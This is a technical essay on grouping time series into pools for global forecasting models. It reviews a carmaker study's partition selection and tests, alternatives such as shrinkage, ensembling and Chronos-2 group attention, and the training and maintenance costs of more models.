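The opening cost is meant to penalise the number of models in a partition and uneven amounts of data within its pools, which Nahrendorf and colleagues treat as a sign of over-fitting risk. They measure unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every series has the same amount of data and approaches 1 when one series has almost all of it. Four series with 10, 10, 10 and 90 months of data have a coefficient of 0.5.

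The study gives the cost as a product, but all ten printed costs match a sum:

cost ≈ 0.00043 × number of models + 0.039 × imbalance.

In this sum, an increase of 0.1 in imbalance adds as much to the penalty as nine extra models. As a result, pooling by fuel type has a higher penalty than pooling by market, even though it needs only three models rather than 23. The 20 additional market models add about 0.009 to the penalty, and fuel type's greater imbalance outweighs that if its imbalance coefficient is at least 0.22 higher. If the penalty were the number of models times the imbalance, fuel type would have the higher penalty only if its imbalance were more than 7.7 times that of market.

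The sum therefore favours partitions with evenly filled pools, even if they require many models. This could be sensible if uneven pools lead to worse forecasts, but the validation loss should already reflect much of that harm. A company that wants to limit the number of models it maintains would rank fuel type and market in the opposite order. Calling the whole term "complexity" hides the conflict between keeping pools even and keeping the number of models small.

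The penalty per model also appears to depend on which other partitions are in the list. The printed values fit a formula that divides each partition's model count by 92, which is probably the largest count among the candidates. If so, adding a partition with one pool for each of the 412 combinations of market and product line would, with the same λ, cut the penalty per model in every other partition by more than three-quarters.

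At λ = 35, the penalty for adding a model was already small. One more model adds 0.015 to the objective, so it is worth including if it reduces a single series' error by 1.5% of the naive forecast's error. The largest penalty possible under the fitted formula, for 92 models and an imbalance of 1, is 2.7, while the total improvement across the 315 assigned series was 93.8. The unusual penalty formula could therefore have decided between partitions with similar losses, but it is unlikely to have outweighed a large difference in accuracy.

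### Results in the test year

The three selected partitions need 36 models for each type of learner (direct or recursive): 23 for the markets, five for the market clusters and eight for the body types. The fixed alternative, which pools by market, by market and product cluster, and by product line, needs 129 models. The table compares both approaches with global LightGBM models and a naive forecast over the seven test windows. The hybrid model has a separate function for each month ahead, like a direct model, but also uses its forecasts for earlier months as inputs.

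| Method | RMSSE | Pinball loss | WMAPE | Scaled bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 0.547 | 0.321 | 1.265 | −0.241 |
| Global, direct | 0.581 | 0.227 | 0.731 | −0.192 |
| Global, recursive | 0.576 | 0.171 | 0.742 | −0.179 |
| Global, hybrid | 0.478 | 0.154 | 0.677 | 0.469 |
| Average of the three global models | 0.516 | 0.181 | 0.654 | 0.026 |
| Fixed pools | 0.469 | 0.134 | 0.654 | 0.348 |
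| Selected pools | 0.418 | 0.128 | 0.695 | 0.500 |

The selected pools had an 11% lower RMSSE and a 4% lower pinball loss than the fixed pools, but a 6% higher WMAPE and a 44% higher bias. The average of the three global models did as well as the fixed pools on WMAPE and had almost no bias.

The three methods with the lowest RMSSE all have a large positive bias. This seems to mean that their forecasts were too low, because the study describes DeepAR, NBEATSx and the naive forecast, which all have a negative bias, as forecasting too high. For a carmaker, such errors add up across a factory's forecasts, so the factory could order too few parts.

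RMSSE penalises large errors more heavily than WMAPE does, so forecasts from the selected pools may have had fewer large errors and more moderate ones. The two measures also weight the series differently, so the selected pools may have improved forecasts for some kinds of products and worsened them for others.

The choice of loss probably also contributed. The programme selected pools by relative RMSSE, and among the point-forecast measures, the selected pools then did best on RMSSE. A company that judges its planners by WMAPE could use absolute errors in L_ig instead, and the programme might then select different partitions.

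The gains also varied by market. The selected pools were the most accurate method in about 15 of the 23 markets (65%), mostly stable ones with high sales. Nahrendorf and colleagues report that RMSSE improved by 10.3% in mature markets and by 3.7% in growing ones, where histories were short and conditions were changing. Global ensembles remained better in some small or fast-changing markets. They therefore recommend using the selected pools in large, mature markets and a simpler method elsewhere. Which simpler method they recommend is less clear, since their discussion suggests global models for markets with little data, while their conclusion suggests statistical methods for growing ones.

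### What the significance tests add

Nahrendorf and colleagues checked the ranking with a test that Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, designed for forecasting models that may be misspecified. As *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) explains, the test regresses Δ, the difference between two methods' losses in each period, on information available beforehand, such as a constant and earlier values of Δ. If recent results don't help predict which method will do better next, and neither is better on average, all the coefficients should be zero. With only a constant, the regression becomes the older Diebold-Mariano test of whether the average difference is zero. A pair of one-sided tests then shows which method is more accurate.

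The carmaker study compared each pair of methods using one-sided tests. The tests used squared error for point forecasts and, for quantile forecasts, an approximation of the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the error of a whole predicted distribution. Both sets of tests favoured the selected pools over the fixed ones, but neither covered WMAPE or bias, on which the fixed pools did better.

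The seven windows provide less evidence than seven independent windows would, because neighbouring windows share five of their six months and only the first and last do not overlap. The researchers corrected the standard errors for correlation up to five steps apart, which matches the overlap, but such corrections are unreliable when the data cover few periods. Having thousands of series does not fully solve this, because a supply shortage or a tax change can affect many of them in the same month. All the windows also come from one year, so a low p-value is only weak evidence that the same pools would win in another year.

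Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, also note that the test assumes each model is estimated on a rolling window of fixed width. They prove that the hypothesis of equal accuracy given current information cannot hold under this scheme, so rejecting it is weak evidence that one method is better. They also show that the simpler test of equal average accuracy can have a false alarm rate far from the stated one (large size distortions). If Nahrendorf and colleagues added each new month to the training data without dropping an old one, their models also fail to meet the fixed-width assumption.

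A more direct check would be to report the difference in RMSSE between the two sets of pools for each window and repeat the comparison in another year. Zhu and Timmermann also propose an alternative test with better properties.

### Are hierarchical pools "non-optimal"?

On these data, one set of hierarchical pools had a higher RMSSE and pinball loss than another set of pools. Nahrendorf and colleagues conclude more broadly that purely hierarchical pooling is "non-optimal", which is harder to support, partly because the two sets differ less than their labels suggest.

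Market is a level of the company's hierarchy and belongs to both sets. Body type is outside that hierarchy, but the company had this classification before anyone looked at the forecasts. Only the market clusters came from an algorithm. The test therefore mainly compares two combinations of existing labels, one chosen in advance and the other chosen with validation data, rather than fixed groups with algorithmic ones. It does show that product attributes outside the formal hierarchy are worth including among the candidates.

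The selected pools are also much larger. Leaving out market, which both sets share, the fixed set has 106 pools averaging 83 series each, and the selected set has 13 pools averaging 675. At 43 months per series, each model has on average about 3,600 observations in the fixed set and 29,000 in the selected set. LightGBM used 40 inputs and trees with up to 77 leaves, so the smaller pools may have had too little data. A coarser level of the hierarchy, such as product cluster without the division by market, might have produced much of the same gain.

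The fixed pools did not go through the same selection either. The researchers ran the programme on hierarchical partitions alone, but compared the results only in validation. The full list must do at least as well there at the same λ, because it includes every hierarchical partition. Forecasting the test year with the best hierarchical selection would have shown how much the additional partitions helped.

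It is also unclear how much the pools contributed compared with averaging. Each pooled method averages six forecasts, while each individual global model produces one. The average of the three global models includes the hybrid, which the pooled methods leave out. The closest global benchmark would average several direct and recursive models trained on all the series with different random seeds. Market cluster and body type were inputs to the global models, as store and department were in M5. A single model could therefore learn some differences between these groups without separate pools.

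Random partitions would help separate these explanations. A forecaster could keep the market partition and replace the five market clusters and eight body types with random groups of the same sizes. If the RMSSE stayed near 0.418, the gain would come from larger pools and averaging. If it rose towards 0.469, the choice of groups would matter.

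## Sharing without hard groups

When series are partitioned into pools, a product on the border between two pools gets a model trained on data from only one of them. A forecaster can make the grouping less strict by giving one model the group labels as inputs, averaging models from several partitions, pulling each series' parameters towards a group mean, or starting from a model pretrained on many unrelated series. A poor choice of groups usually does less harm with these methods, although someone still has to choose labels, features or groups.

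### Group labels and features as inputs

A label can do the work of a separate pool. In the first section, the local models for products A and B were 0.825 + 0.30 × previous week and 0.925 + 0.20 × previous week. Let D be 0 for A and 1 for B. If the forecaster adds two columns to the shared table, D and D × previous week, least squares gives

target = 0.825 + 0.30 × previous week + 0.10 × D − 0.10 × D × previous week,

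which reproduces both local models exactly. Adding D alone would change nothing here, because A and B have the same average input and the same average target. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a global linear model with a label for every series, each multiplied by the lags, is equivalent to a set of local models. It therefore has their capacity too, and their risk of over-fitting.

Tree models and neural networks can form such combinations themselves. A tree can use the department for some values of last week's sales and ignore it for others. The departments then share only part of the forecasting rule, which a partition does not allow.

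Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared grouping series by label with pooling them, using all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, which range from hourly to yearly data and come from many subject areas. They forecast one step ahead from 12 lags, the most that the shortest series allowed. One version trained a separate model for each frequency. Another trained a single network on all the series, with each series' frequency and other features as extra inputs.

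| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Local ARIMA | 0.7618 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 0.7644 |
| Local Theta | 0.7745 |
| Linear, one model | 0.9279 |
| Linear, one model per frequency | 0.8559 |
| Neural network, one model | 0.8149 |
| Neural network, one model per frequency | 0.7632 |
| Neural network, one model with frequency and features | 0.7596 |

Splitting the series by frequency reduced the network's error by 6%, and adding the extra inputs without splitting reduced it by 7%. The two results differ by only 0.5%, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman call them equivalent.

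The comparison is slightly biased towards the single network. Its extra features summarise each series' past, so they may have given it information that 12 lags could not, while the networks for each frequency had only the lags. It would have been fairer to give those networks the same features, or to give the single network the frequency as its only extra feature. The experiment also didn't include a linear model with features, which would probably have gained much less unless the features were multiplied by the lags. For a flexible model with plenty of data, though, the experiment is good evidence that a known label works about as well as an input to one model as it does for dividing series between separate models.

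A series' size can also be an input. Dividing each series by its typical size removes information such as whether a road is nearly full or nearly empty. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman rescaled the series but gave the network the original scale as an extra column, the mean absolute error was 2.5% lower than with rescaling alone, averaged over their datasets. MASE, a scale-free measure of error, fell by only 0.2%.

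The forecaster still decides which labels and features to give the model. A model can ignore a useless department label if it has enough data, but a product label with thousands of values makes it easy for the model to memorise individual histories.

### Averaging over several partitions

The M5 winner averaged forecasts from three fixed partitions. Godahewa and colleagues did the same with clusters, so that a series grouped badly in one partition could be grouped better in another. They cite an identity from Krogh and Vedelsby that shows why averaging helps:

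squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts around their average.

Suppose a product sells 9 units and the models from two partitions forecast 8 and 12. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average forecast of 10 has a squared error of 1, and the difference of 4 is the variance of the two forecasts. Whenever the forecasts differ, their average therefore has a lower squared error than they do on average. It need not beat the best forecast, and here it only ties with the forecast of 8.

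Godahewa and colleagues created different partitions in two ways. First, they grouped the series into two clusters, then three, and so on up to seven, which requires 27 models and gives each series six forecasts. Second, they kept the number of clusters fixed and restarted the algorithm from different centres. Varying the number of clusters generally worked better, perhaps because restarts often lead to similar clusters.

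The table shows the change in average sMAPE relative to one global model, on the same eight datasets as the earlier comparison of feature clusters with random groups. "Six clusterings" is the average over k-means clusterings with two to seven clusters, and "six random" is the same average for random groups.

| Dataset | Recurrent: one clustering | Six clusterings | Six random | Linear: one clustering | Six clusterings | Six random |
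|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | −2.2% | −3.3% | −1.2% | −0.5% | −3.1% | −0.6% |
| M4 | −2.2% | −3.9% | −1.2% | −3.4% | −5.6% | −0.3% |
| CIF2016 | −2.9% | −6.1% | −5.8% | −4.8% | −4.1% | −1.7% |
| Household electricity, half-hourly | +0.9% | −0.4% | +0.9% | −0.2% | −0.3% | 0.0% |
| Household electricity, monthly | +2.3% | −5.7% | −4.0% | +0.7% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | +2.1% | +0.8% | +1.1% | −31.8% | −30.6% | −2.5% |
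| Tourism | +2.1% | +2.5% | +3.1% | −3.3% | −4.4% | −0.4% |
| Hospital | −1.8% | −2.5% | −2.0% | +1.5% | −0.7% | +0.2% |

Averaging over clusterings beat a single clustering on seven datasets for the recurrent network and on six for the linear model. It also beat averaging over random groups on every dataset for both models. The random groups used the same number of models and the same averaging, so this is some of the clearest evidence that grouping similar series itself helps. For the recurrent network, however, random groups alone produced much of the gain on three datasets (CIF2016, monthly electricity and hospital).

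Part of the neural networks' gain over the single model may come from how the researchers tuned them. They chose the settings on a random sample of series small enough to resemble one cluster, then used the same settings for the single global network, which may have needed to be larger. Averaging five copies of the single network, each trained from a different random start, changed its error by −4.3% to +1.4%. Averaging over clusterings did better than averaging these copies on six of the eight datasets.

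Clustering cut the linear model's error on the Wikipedia data by almost a third, while the recurrent network had a poor result there. Godahewa and colleagues attribute the poor result to the similarity of the series, but that similarity would leave clustering little to improve in the linear model too.

They also tested an "ensemble of specialists", a version of error-based grouping from the winning M4 competition entry. Each of several models starts with a random half of the series. After each round of training, every series is reassigned to the two models that forecast it best in validation, and its final forecast is the average of those two models' forecasts. With recurrent networks, the ensemble beat the average over k-means clusterings on only three datasets, and with linear models on only two.

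The choice of pools mattered least when Godahewa and colleagues also averaged in local forecasts. On M3, the recurrent network's sMAPE was 14.82 with one model and 14.33 with six clusterings. Averaging each with local exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecasts reduced the errors to 13.54 and 13.46. On M4, the gap between the two shrank from 0.56 to 0.06. The gaps shrank partly because the network's forecast has only a third of the weight in the new average. Even so, adding the two local methods to a single global network improved the M3 and M4 forecasts more than clustering did. On Wikipedia, adding them made the forecasts worse because the local methods did badly there.

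The features, the clustering algorithm and the range of two to seven clusters were chosen by hand, and every forecast had equal weight. Averaging removes the need to pick one number of clusters, but it requires training many more models.

### Shrinking parameters towards a group mean

A simple normal model gives the weight that shrinkage should put on each series' local estimate. Suppose the true slopes in a group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The local estimate b̂ for one series is normally distributed around its true slope with variance v. The most probable slope β is then the one that minimises

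(b̂ − β)² ÷ v + (β − μ)² ÷ τ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = w × b̂ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + v).

If τ² is zero, all the series share one slope, as in a pooled model. If τ² is very large, each series keeps its local estimate.

Take first-order autoregressions with an average slope of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 between series, so that τ² is 0.01. For slopes near 0.5, v is about 0.75 divided by the number of observations. Suppose the local estimate is 0.70 for both a long series and a short one:

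| | 300 observations | 25 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the local estimate, v | 0.0025 | 0.03 |
| Weight on the local estimate, w | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Slope after shrinkage | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The same assumptions give the squared error in the slope that each method would have on average:

| Method | 300 observations | 25 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Local estimate | 0.0025 | 0.0300 |
| One pool | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
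| Two pools, chosen by local estimate | 0.0049 | 0.0084 |
| Shrinkage | 0.0020 | 0.0075 |

One pool contains the series whose local estimates are above 0.5, the other contains those below, and each pool has the best possible slope for its members. The pools still do worse than shrinkage because a series with an estimate of 0.51 gets the same slope as one with 0.80, but a quite different slope from one with 0.49.

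Shrinkage loses this advantage when the series fall into distinct types. In the earlier example with slopes of 0.3 and 0.7, pooling the series correctly into two groups gave far better forecasts than the best weighted average of the local and pooled forecasts, which is closely related to shrinkage. A forecaster who suspects distinct types can shrink each series towards the mean of its own type, but must first identify the types.

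Shrinkage also reduces the error from putting a series in the wrong group, compared with a hard partition, but mainly for long series. If a series with a true slope of 0.5 joins a group whose mean is 0.3, a shared model is off by 0.2. With the weights above, shrinkage is off by 0.04 on average for the long series but by 0.15 for the short one. Shrinkage therefore gives little protection against wrong grouping to short series, which are the hardest to place in a group.

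In tests by Pesaran and colleagues on house prices and consumer prices, shrinkage beat local models for nearly every series. But they compared shrinkage only with local models and a single pool, not with several well-chosen pools.

The forecaster has to decide which parameters to shrink and which group's mean to shrink them towards. Estimating μ and τ² takes a reasonable number of series per group. The formula also needs parameters that have the same meaning in every series, which boosted trees lack. Ma and colleagues did something similar for neural networks by penalising each group's network for moving away from the global one.

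### Pretrained models with separate training by store

A pretrained forecasting model has learned common patterns, such as weekly cycles and trends, from outside data. A forecaster can use it without further training (zero-shot forecasting) or fine-tune it by continuing the training on the company's own series. A forecaster who fine-tunes the model still has to decide which series to train together.

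Yang, Cao and Liu (2025), in *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling*, tested this on the M5 data. They used the M5 winner's partitions, training separate models by store, by store and category, and by store and department, then averaged the three forecasts with equal weights. Two of the models in the table, TEMPO and Chronos, are pretrained. PatchTST is a transformer, a type of neural network, that is not pretrained, and DeepAR is the recurrent network from earlier sections. The scores are WRMSSE.

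| Model | One model | Average over three partitions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.556 | 0.523 | −5.8% |
| PatchTST | 0.700 | 0.621 | −11.2% |
| TEMPO | 0.971 | 0.914 | −5.9% |
| Chronos | 2.436 | 2.205 | −9.5% |

The partitions helped every model, but the pretrained ones remained far behind. The competition's exponential smoothing benchmark had scored about 0.67. Chronos's error was 0.945 for product-store series but 3.19 for Walmart's total sales, so it must have erred in the same direction for most products. Forecasts near the median of sparse sales would have that effect because they are too low on average. A 9.5% gain from such a poor starting point is weak evidence of how much partitions would help a well-adapted pretrained model.

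Yang and colleagues also report PatchTST results for each partition separately. Training by store gave 0.634, by store and department 0.635, and by store and category 0.639. Most of the improvement from 0.700 to 0.621 therefore came from splitting, and averaging added only about 2%. In earlier M5 experiments with DeepAR by Oliveira and Ramos, by contrast, splitting hardly changed RMSSE and averaging improved it more. PatchTST processes each series separately, and Yang and colleagues did little to tune it, so a single model may have needed more capacity or the store labels as inputs. They could have tested whether the stores themselves mattered by also training on random groups.

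Yang and colleagues then applied the models trained on M5 to three other sales datasets. Without further training, the averaged version of Chronos had a squared error 7% to 11% lower than the single model. The other retailers' stores don't correspond to Walmart's, so this gain probably came mostly from averaging. After training on each new dataset, the gain fell to between 1% and 3%. Training made a much larger difference, cutting the single model's squared error on one dataset from 2.53 to 0.04.

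Averaging different kinds of model improved the M5 score, where lower is better. In the paper's calculation, the winner's LightGBM forecasts scored 0.523, and averaging them with PatchTST's forecasts reduced this to 0.499.

### Grouping series at prediction time

Chronos-2, a later pretrained model from Amazon, lets the user group series without any training. Each series in a batch has a group number, and the model forecasts each series using data from all the series with the same number. If no other series has that number, the model forecasts the series independently. Changing the groups doesn't change the model's parameters.

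The model in *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) rescales each series and cuts it into segments of 16 time steps. It then alternates between two kinds of attention layer, which update the representation of each segment with a weighted average of others. Time attention combines segments of the same series, while group attention combines segments from the same period, but only across series in the same group. Because the model calculates the weights from the data, it can give an irrelevant series little influence.

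A Chronos-2 group is closer to a multivariate model than a pool is, because one product's latest sales can affect another's forecast. *Chronos-2* (2025), the first report on the model, suggests grouping series that have a common source or shared metadata, so a store or department could be a group. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Toto, another pretrained model, shares information between series in a similar way.

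Ansari and colleagues measured the effect of group attention by switching it off. They used a skill score, the average percentage reduction in error relative to repeating the last seasonal cycle. Group attention raised the score by 4.1 points on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. But 68 of those tasks involve several related quantities or outside information such as promotions and weather, which the model also uses through group attention, so the gain does not measure the value of grouping similar products.

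Two other benchmarks consist mainly of single series with no such information. Training the model without group attention lowered its score by 1.6 points on the benchmark with mostly short histories and by 0.9 points on the one with longer histories. Again, other series seem to help most when a series has little data of its own. On the benchmark with longer histories, Chronos-2 was not significantly more accurate than TimesFM-2.5, a pretrained model that forecasts each series separately.

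Ansari and colleagues ran the most direct test of a fixed hierarchy on 110 components of the German consumer price index from 2021 to 2025, grouped by official class, such as food and non-alcoholic drinks. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as local ARIMA and exponential smoothing without the groups, but with them it had lower errors than both on most components, at 3 and 12 months ahead. They did not try random groups or one group of all 110, so it is unclear whether the official classes were a good choice or whether any group would have helped.

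Adding unrelated series may not harm a forecast, depending on the model. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) tested pretrained models on random walks, for which the best forecast is the latest value. Chronos-2's error was 1.02 times that of this forecast, and the ratio stayed at 1.02 when the model also received past values of other random walks. For another model, the same addition raised the ratio from 1.07 to 4.75. However, Chronos-2 also made little use of a helpful series, as its ratio fell only to 0.98 when the added series ran ahead of the one being forecast.

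These models may reduce the need for pools because they can forecast without being trained on the company's data. On the benchmark of 100 tasks, Chronos-2 had a skill score of 35.5% without task-specific training, compared with 21.7% for LightGBM models trained on each dataset. Iyer and Dabbeeru, by contrast, found LightGBM still among the most accurate methods on four retailers' data. A retailer cannot tell from either comparison whether a pretrained model would beat tree models trained on well-chosen pools.

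With Chronos-2, the user still has to choose the groups. Sharing across separate series is off by default. Ansari and colleagues warn that it can reduce accuracy when the series are unrelated or behave very differently, and they recommend testing it on past data first. Chronos-2 cannot take fixed labels such as department as inputs, so grouping is the main way to indicate which products belong together. The developers trained it on groups of up to 32 series and found benefits with groups of up to about 256. At that size, a user would have to divide Walmart's 30,490 series into at least 120 groups.

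## What more pools cost to train and maintain

Splitting series into more pools increases the number of models, even if total training time hardly changes. This mainly adds human work, since people have to tune, check and repair the models.

### From pools to models

A pool often needs more than one model. For the carmaker's six-month forecasts, Nahrendorf and colleagues used a direct model for each month and one recursive model for all six. They trained each separately for nine quantiles, so a pool needed (6 + 1) × 9 = 63 models. The table applies this count to their selected pools, their fixed pools and a single global pool, with monthly retraining.

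| | Global | Selected pools | Fixed pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools | 1 | 36 | 129 |
| Models for one quantile | 7 | 252 | 903 |
| Models for nine quantiles | 63 | 2,268 | 8,127 |
| Training runs per year | 756 | 27,216 | 97,524 |

Reducing the number of models per pool may be easier than reducing the number of pools. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) avoids quantile models by using conformal inference, which uses the model's errors on validation data to build a range around a single forecast. This would cut the carmaker's 63 models per pool to seven. But the method needs enough validation data, and Zanotti had to drop about 2,200 of the M5 series because they were too short.

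Some neural networks in *Intermittent time series forecasting* predict a whole distribution for every future period at once. With one such network per pool, 129 pools would need only 129 models. The most accurate global model in that study, a small network called TiDE, works this way and needed less computing than the larger networks. However, the study covered only sparse series, and the carmaker's series are not sparse.

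### Why training time may stay the same

The carmaker has about 190,000 monthly observations. The selected and fixed pools each come from three partitions, so retraining either set means processing up to about 36 million rows (190,000 × 3 × 63), even though one set has 93 more pools than the other. Retraining the global models means processing a third as many rows.

Total machine time is roughly

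time per model × number of models + time per row × number of rows.

The time per model covers tasks such as loading data and saving the result. If these tasks take two seconds per model, each retraining takes 3.3 hours longer with the fixed pools than with the selected ones.

This overhead matters most when pools are very small. Zhao and Abolghasemi had about 80 million rows of M5 data. One pool per product divides these into 3,049 tables of 26,320 rows, and one local model per series divides them into 42,686 tables of 1,880. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) found that training one global model made boosted trees and simple neural networks very fast per series, because it avoided the overhead of fitting each series separately. In *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, Wellens, Udenio and Boute (2022) cite tests on a Greek retailer's data in which local machine-learning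 methods took 4.25 times as long as statistical ones, while a set of global methods took a third as long.

Pools can also train in parallel. Wellens and colleagues report that one of the M5 winner's store models takes 10 to 20 minutes to train on a server. Training ten in sequence takes about two or three hours, but ten servers could finish in 10 to 20 minutes. The company still pays for the same number of machine-hours, and if the pools differ in size, it has to wait for the largest.

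### The work that each model adds

The amount of tuning grows with the number of pools unless the pools share settings. Oliveira and Ramos needed 7,700 tuning trials, 50 for each of their 154 networks. The M5 winner avoided most of this work by leaving most settings untuned. Choosing pools from the data also requires training models for candidate pools that the forecaster later rejects. Comparing 200 candidate pools, with seven models per pool and 12 validation folds, takes 16,800 training runs for a single quantile.

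More models also mean more failures. If one training run in a thousand fails, the carmaker's staff would have to fix about eight failures a month with the fixed pools, two a month with the selected pools and fewer than one a year with the global models. But a failed global model can leave all 4,386 series without a forecast, while a failed pool model affects only its own series, which still have forecasts from the other two partitions.

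Small pools are harder to monitor because their average error varies more by chance. Apart from the shared market pools, the fixed pools average 83 series and the selected ones 675. If errors are unrelated across series, the average error of a typical fixed pool varies by chance nearly three times as much as that of a selected one. With the fixed pools, staff would have to tolerate more false alarms or take longer to notice a model that has stopped working.

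For a company of this size, staff time probably matters more than computing. Wellens and colleagues assume that each model takes ten minutes on a cloud machine costing $0.79 an hour, or about 13 cents per model. At that price, the 70,000 extra training runs for the fixed pools would cost about $9,000 a year, and the carmaker's models are much smaller than the store models behind this estimate.

Computing costs matter more for a large retailer. Wellens and colleagues consider one that has 1,000 stores with 100,000 products each and retrains every two weeks. If each model covers about 3,000 products and each series gets six forecasts, as in the M5 winner's method, the retailer would train 5.2 million models a year for about $686,000.

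### What larger ensembles add

In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) measured how accuracy and computing time change when a forecaster averages more global models. He used 28,298 daily series from M5 and 15,053 weekly series from VN1, a 2024 competition with sales from 46 retailers. He trained eight kinds of model on M5 and ten on VN1, then averaged the two to five most accurate or the two to five fastest. The table shows selected M5 results, with the computing time for a test year in which he retrained the models every week.

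| Forecast | RMSSE | Scaled quantile loss | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost alone | 0.739 | 0.246 | 4.3 |
| Two most accurate | 0.741 | 0.244 | 16.6 |
| Four most accurate | 0.743 | 0.241 | 25.7 |
| Five most accurate | 0.748 | 0.242 | 30.6 |
| Two fastest | 0.798 | 0.257 | 6.1 |
| Four fastest | 0.751 | 0.242 | 15.2 |

Zanotti concludes that ensembles consistently improve forecasts, but on M5 no ensemble had a lower RMSSE than XGBoost alone. The best ensemble reduced the quantile loss by 2% and took six times as long. On VN1, averaging two neural networks reduced the RMSSE by 5% compared with the better one alone and took 2.3 times as long, but raised the quantile loss. Zanotti also used the test period to identify the most accurate models, which favours the ensembles built from them.

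The study did not vary the pools. The costs it reports are most relevant to adding whole partitions, because adding a partition, like adding a global model, means processing all the data again, while splitting an existing partition more finely does not. The accuracy results are less relevant because Zanotti averaged different kinds of model trained on the same data, rather than models of the same kind trained on different pools.

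### Retraining less often

Retraining less often offsets some of the cost of having more pools. In Zanotti's cost figures for M5, retraining monthly instead of weekly cut XGBoost's computing cost by 71% but a simple neural network's by only 31%. Judging by the figures for different retraining intervals, training made up about 94% of XGBoost's cost with weekly retraining and about 40% of the network's. Most of the rest came from producing forecasts, which a company needs however rarely it retrains.

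In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) also measured how much forecasts for the same date change from one day to the next, or from one week to the next for weekly data. Large changes disrupt planning. He tested ten kinds of global model on M5, VN1 and 2,557 daily series from M4, though not every kind on every dataset. The table compares weekly retraining on M5 with training once before the test year. CatBoost is another boosted-tree program. A change score of zero means the forecasts never changed.

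| Model | RMSSE: weekly | Once | Quantile loss: weekly | Once | Change score: weekly | Once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.737 | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.253 | 0.075 | 0.073 |
| CatBoost | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.120 | 0.023 |
| Simple neural network | 0.803 | 0.800 | 0.263 | 0.276 | 0.499 | 0.552 |
| Convolutional network | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.497 | 0.003 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 0.747 | 0.782 | 0.249 | 0.288 | 0.104 | 0.000 |

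Training only once barely affected the global models' RMSSE, but it raised the quantile loss of most of them by 2% to 5%. Zanotti recommends retraining every 21 to 30 days on daily data and up to every eight weeks on weekly data. The effect on stability varied widely. Forecasts from CatBoost and the convolutional network became much steadier, while XGBoost's hardly changed.

A model can produce steady forecasts and steady errors and still be poor. On VN1, the convolutional network and another network had an RMSSE of exactly 1.960 at every retraining interval, which suggests that neither had learned much. XGBoost's error on M4 also stayed almost constant, at about 18, compared with 1.6 for linear regression.

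Zanotti argues that global models tolerate rare retraining better than local ones because they learn from many series. The comparison seems unfair to exponential smoothing, which can normally update its level with each new observation without re-estimating its parameters. Its change score of zero implies that it received no new sales all year, whereas the global models still used the latest sales as inputs. With weekly retraining, exponential smoothing had a lower RMSSE than every global model except XGBoost.

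If less frequent retraining does no harm, a company can maintain more pools with the same number of training runs. The carmaker could retrain 129 pools four times a year with only about 20% more runs than it would take to retrain 36 pools monthly. But Zanotti tested only models trained on a whole dataset, and he describes demand in the retail data as stable. Small pools, or products with short life cycles like the carmaker's, may need more frequent retraining.

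### Reusing trained models

Wellens and colleagues reduced training time by reusing parts of models. They started with the M5 winner's ten recursive store models and replaced them in three steps:

1. Train one LightGBM model for each of the three states, on a random sample about as large as one store's data.
2. Copy each state's model to all the stores in that state.
3. Keep the trees' splits, but recalculate the prediction in each leaf from the store's own sales in the latest year.

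Finding the splits is the slowest part of training a tree, so the method finds them for three models instead of ten. It matched the original accuracy on average over five random seeds and took about 25% less time. Skipping the third step cut the time by about 70% but raised the error by 5%. Wellens and colleagues attribute much of the extra time the third step takes to LightGBM's inefficient function for recalculating leaves.

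The state models used only a quarter to a third of their state's data and had no store label as an input, so the 5% loss does not show that three state pools are worse than ten store pools. Training the state models on all the data with a store label would make the comparison fairer, though it would save less training time. Oliveira and Ramos trained networks on full state pools and on full store pools, and the two sets had almost the same RMSSE.

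### Why capacity and upkeep can disagree

A scheme with few models can have a large statistical capacity. Compare one neural network that has 400,000 parameters with 1,000 local linear models that have 12 coefficients each:

| | One large network | 1,000 linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 400,000 | 12,000 |
| Models to maintain | 1 | 1,000 |
| Typical training time | Minutes to hours | Seconds |

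If every parameter uses the same number of bits, the network's capacity penalty in the earlier theoretical bound is almost six times as large. Parameter count is a crude measure of capacity, especially for networks, but it shows why a penalty on the number of models cannot prevent over-fitting. Such a penalty would favour the network, even though it has more capacity and takes longer to train.

A smaller network, with 12 lags and five layers of 32 units, has about 4,700 parameters, fewer than the linear models combined, but would probably still take longer to train. Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat extra lags and a more flexible model as alternatives to splitting the series. Both add capacity without adding models to maintain.

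### Choosing a point on the curve

A forecaster can plot each partition's validation error against its number of models and ignore any partition that another one matches or beats on both. Applying this to Oliveira and Ramos's M5 networks leaves five options. The errors below come from their test period rather than a validation period, so they only illustrate the method.

| Pools | Number | MASE | Reduction per added model |
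|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 1 | 0.572 | – |
| State | 3 | 0.564 | 0.0040 |
| Department | 7 | 0.559 | 0.0013 |
| State and category | 9 | 0.553 | 0.0030 |
| State and department | 21 | 0.551 | 0.0002 |

*The elbow rule* draws a straight line between the ends of the curve and picks the point furthest below it, which here is nine pools. The choice depends on which partitions the forecaster tried. Without the 21-pool partition, the line would end at nine pools and the rule would pick three. The rule also doesn't account for the cost of a model.

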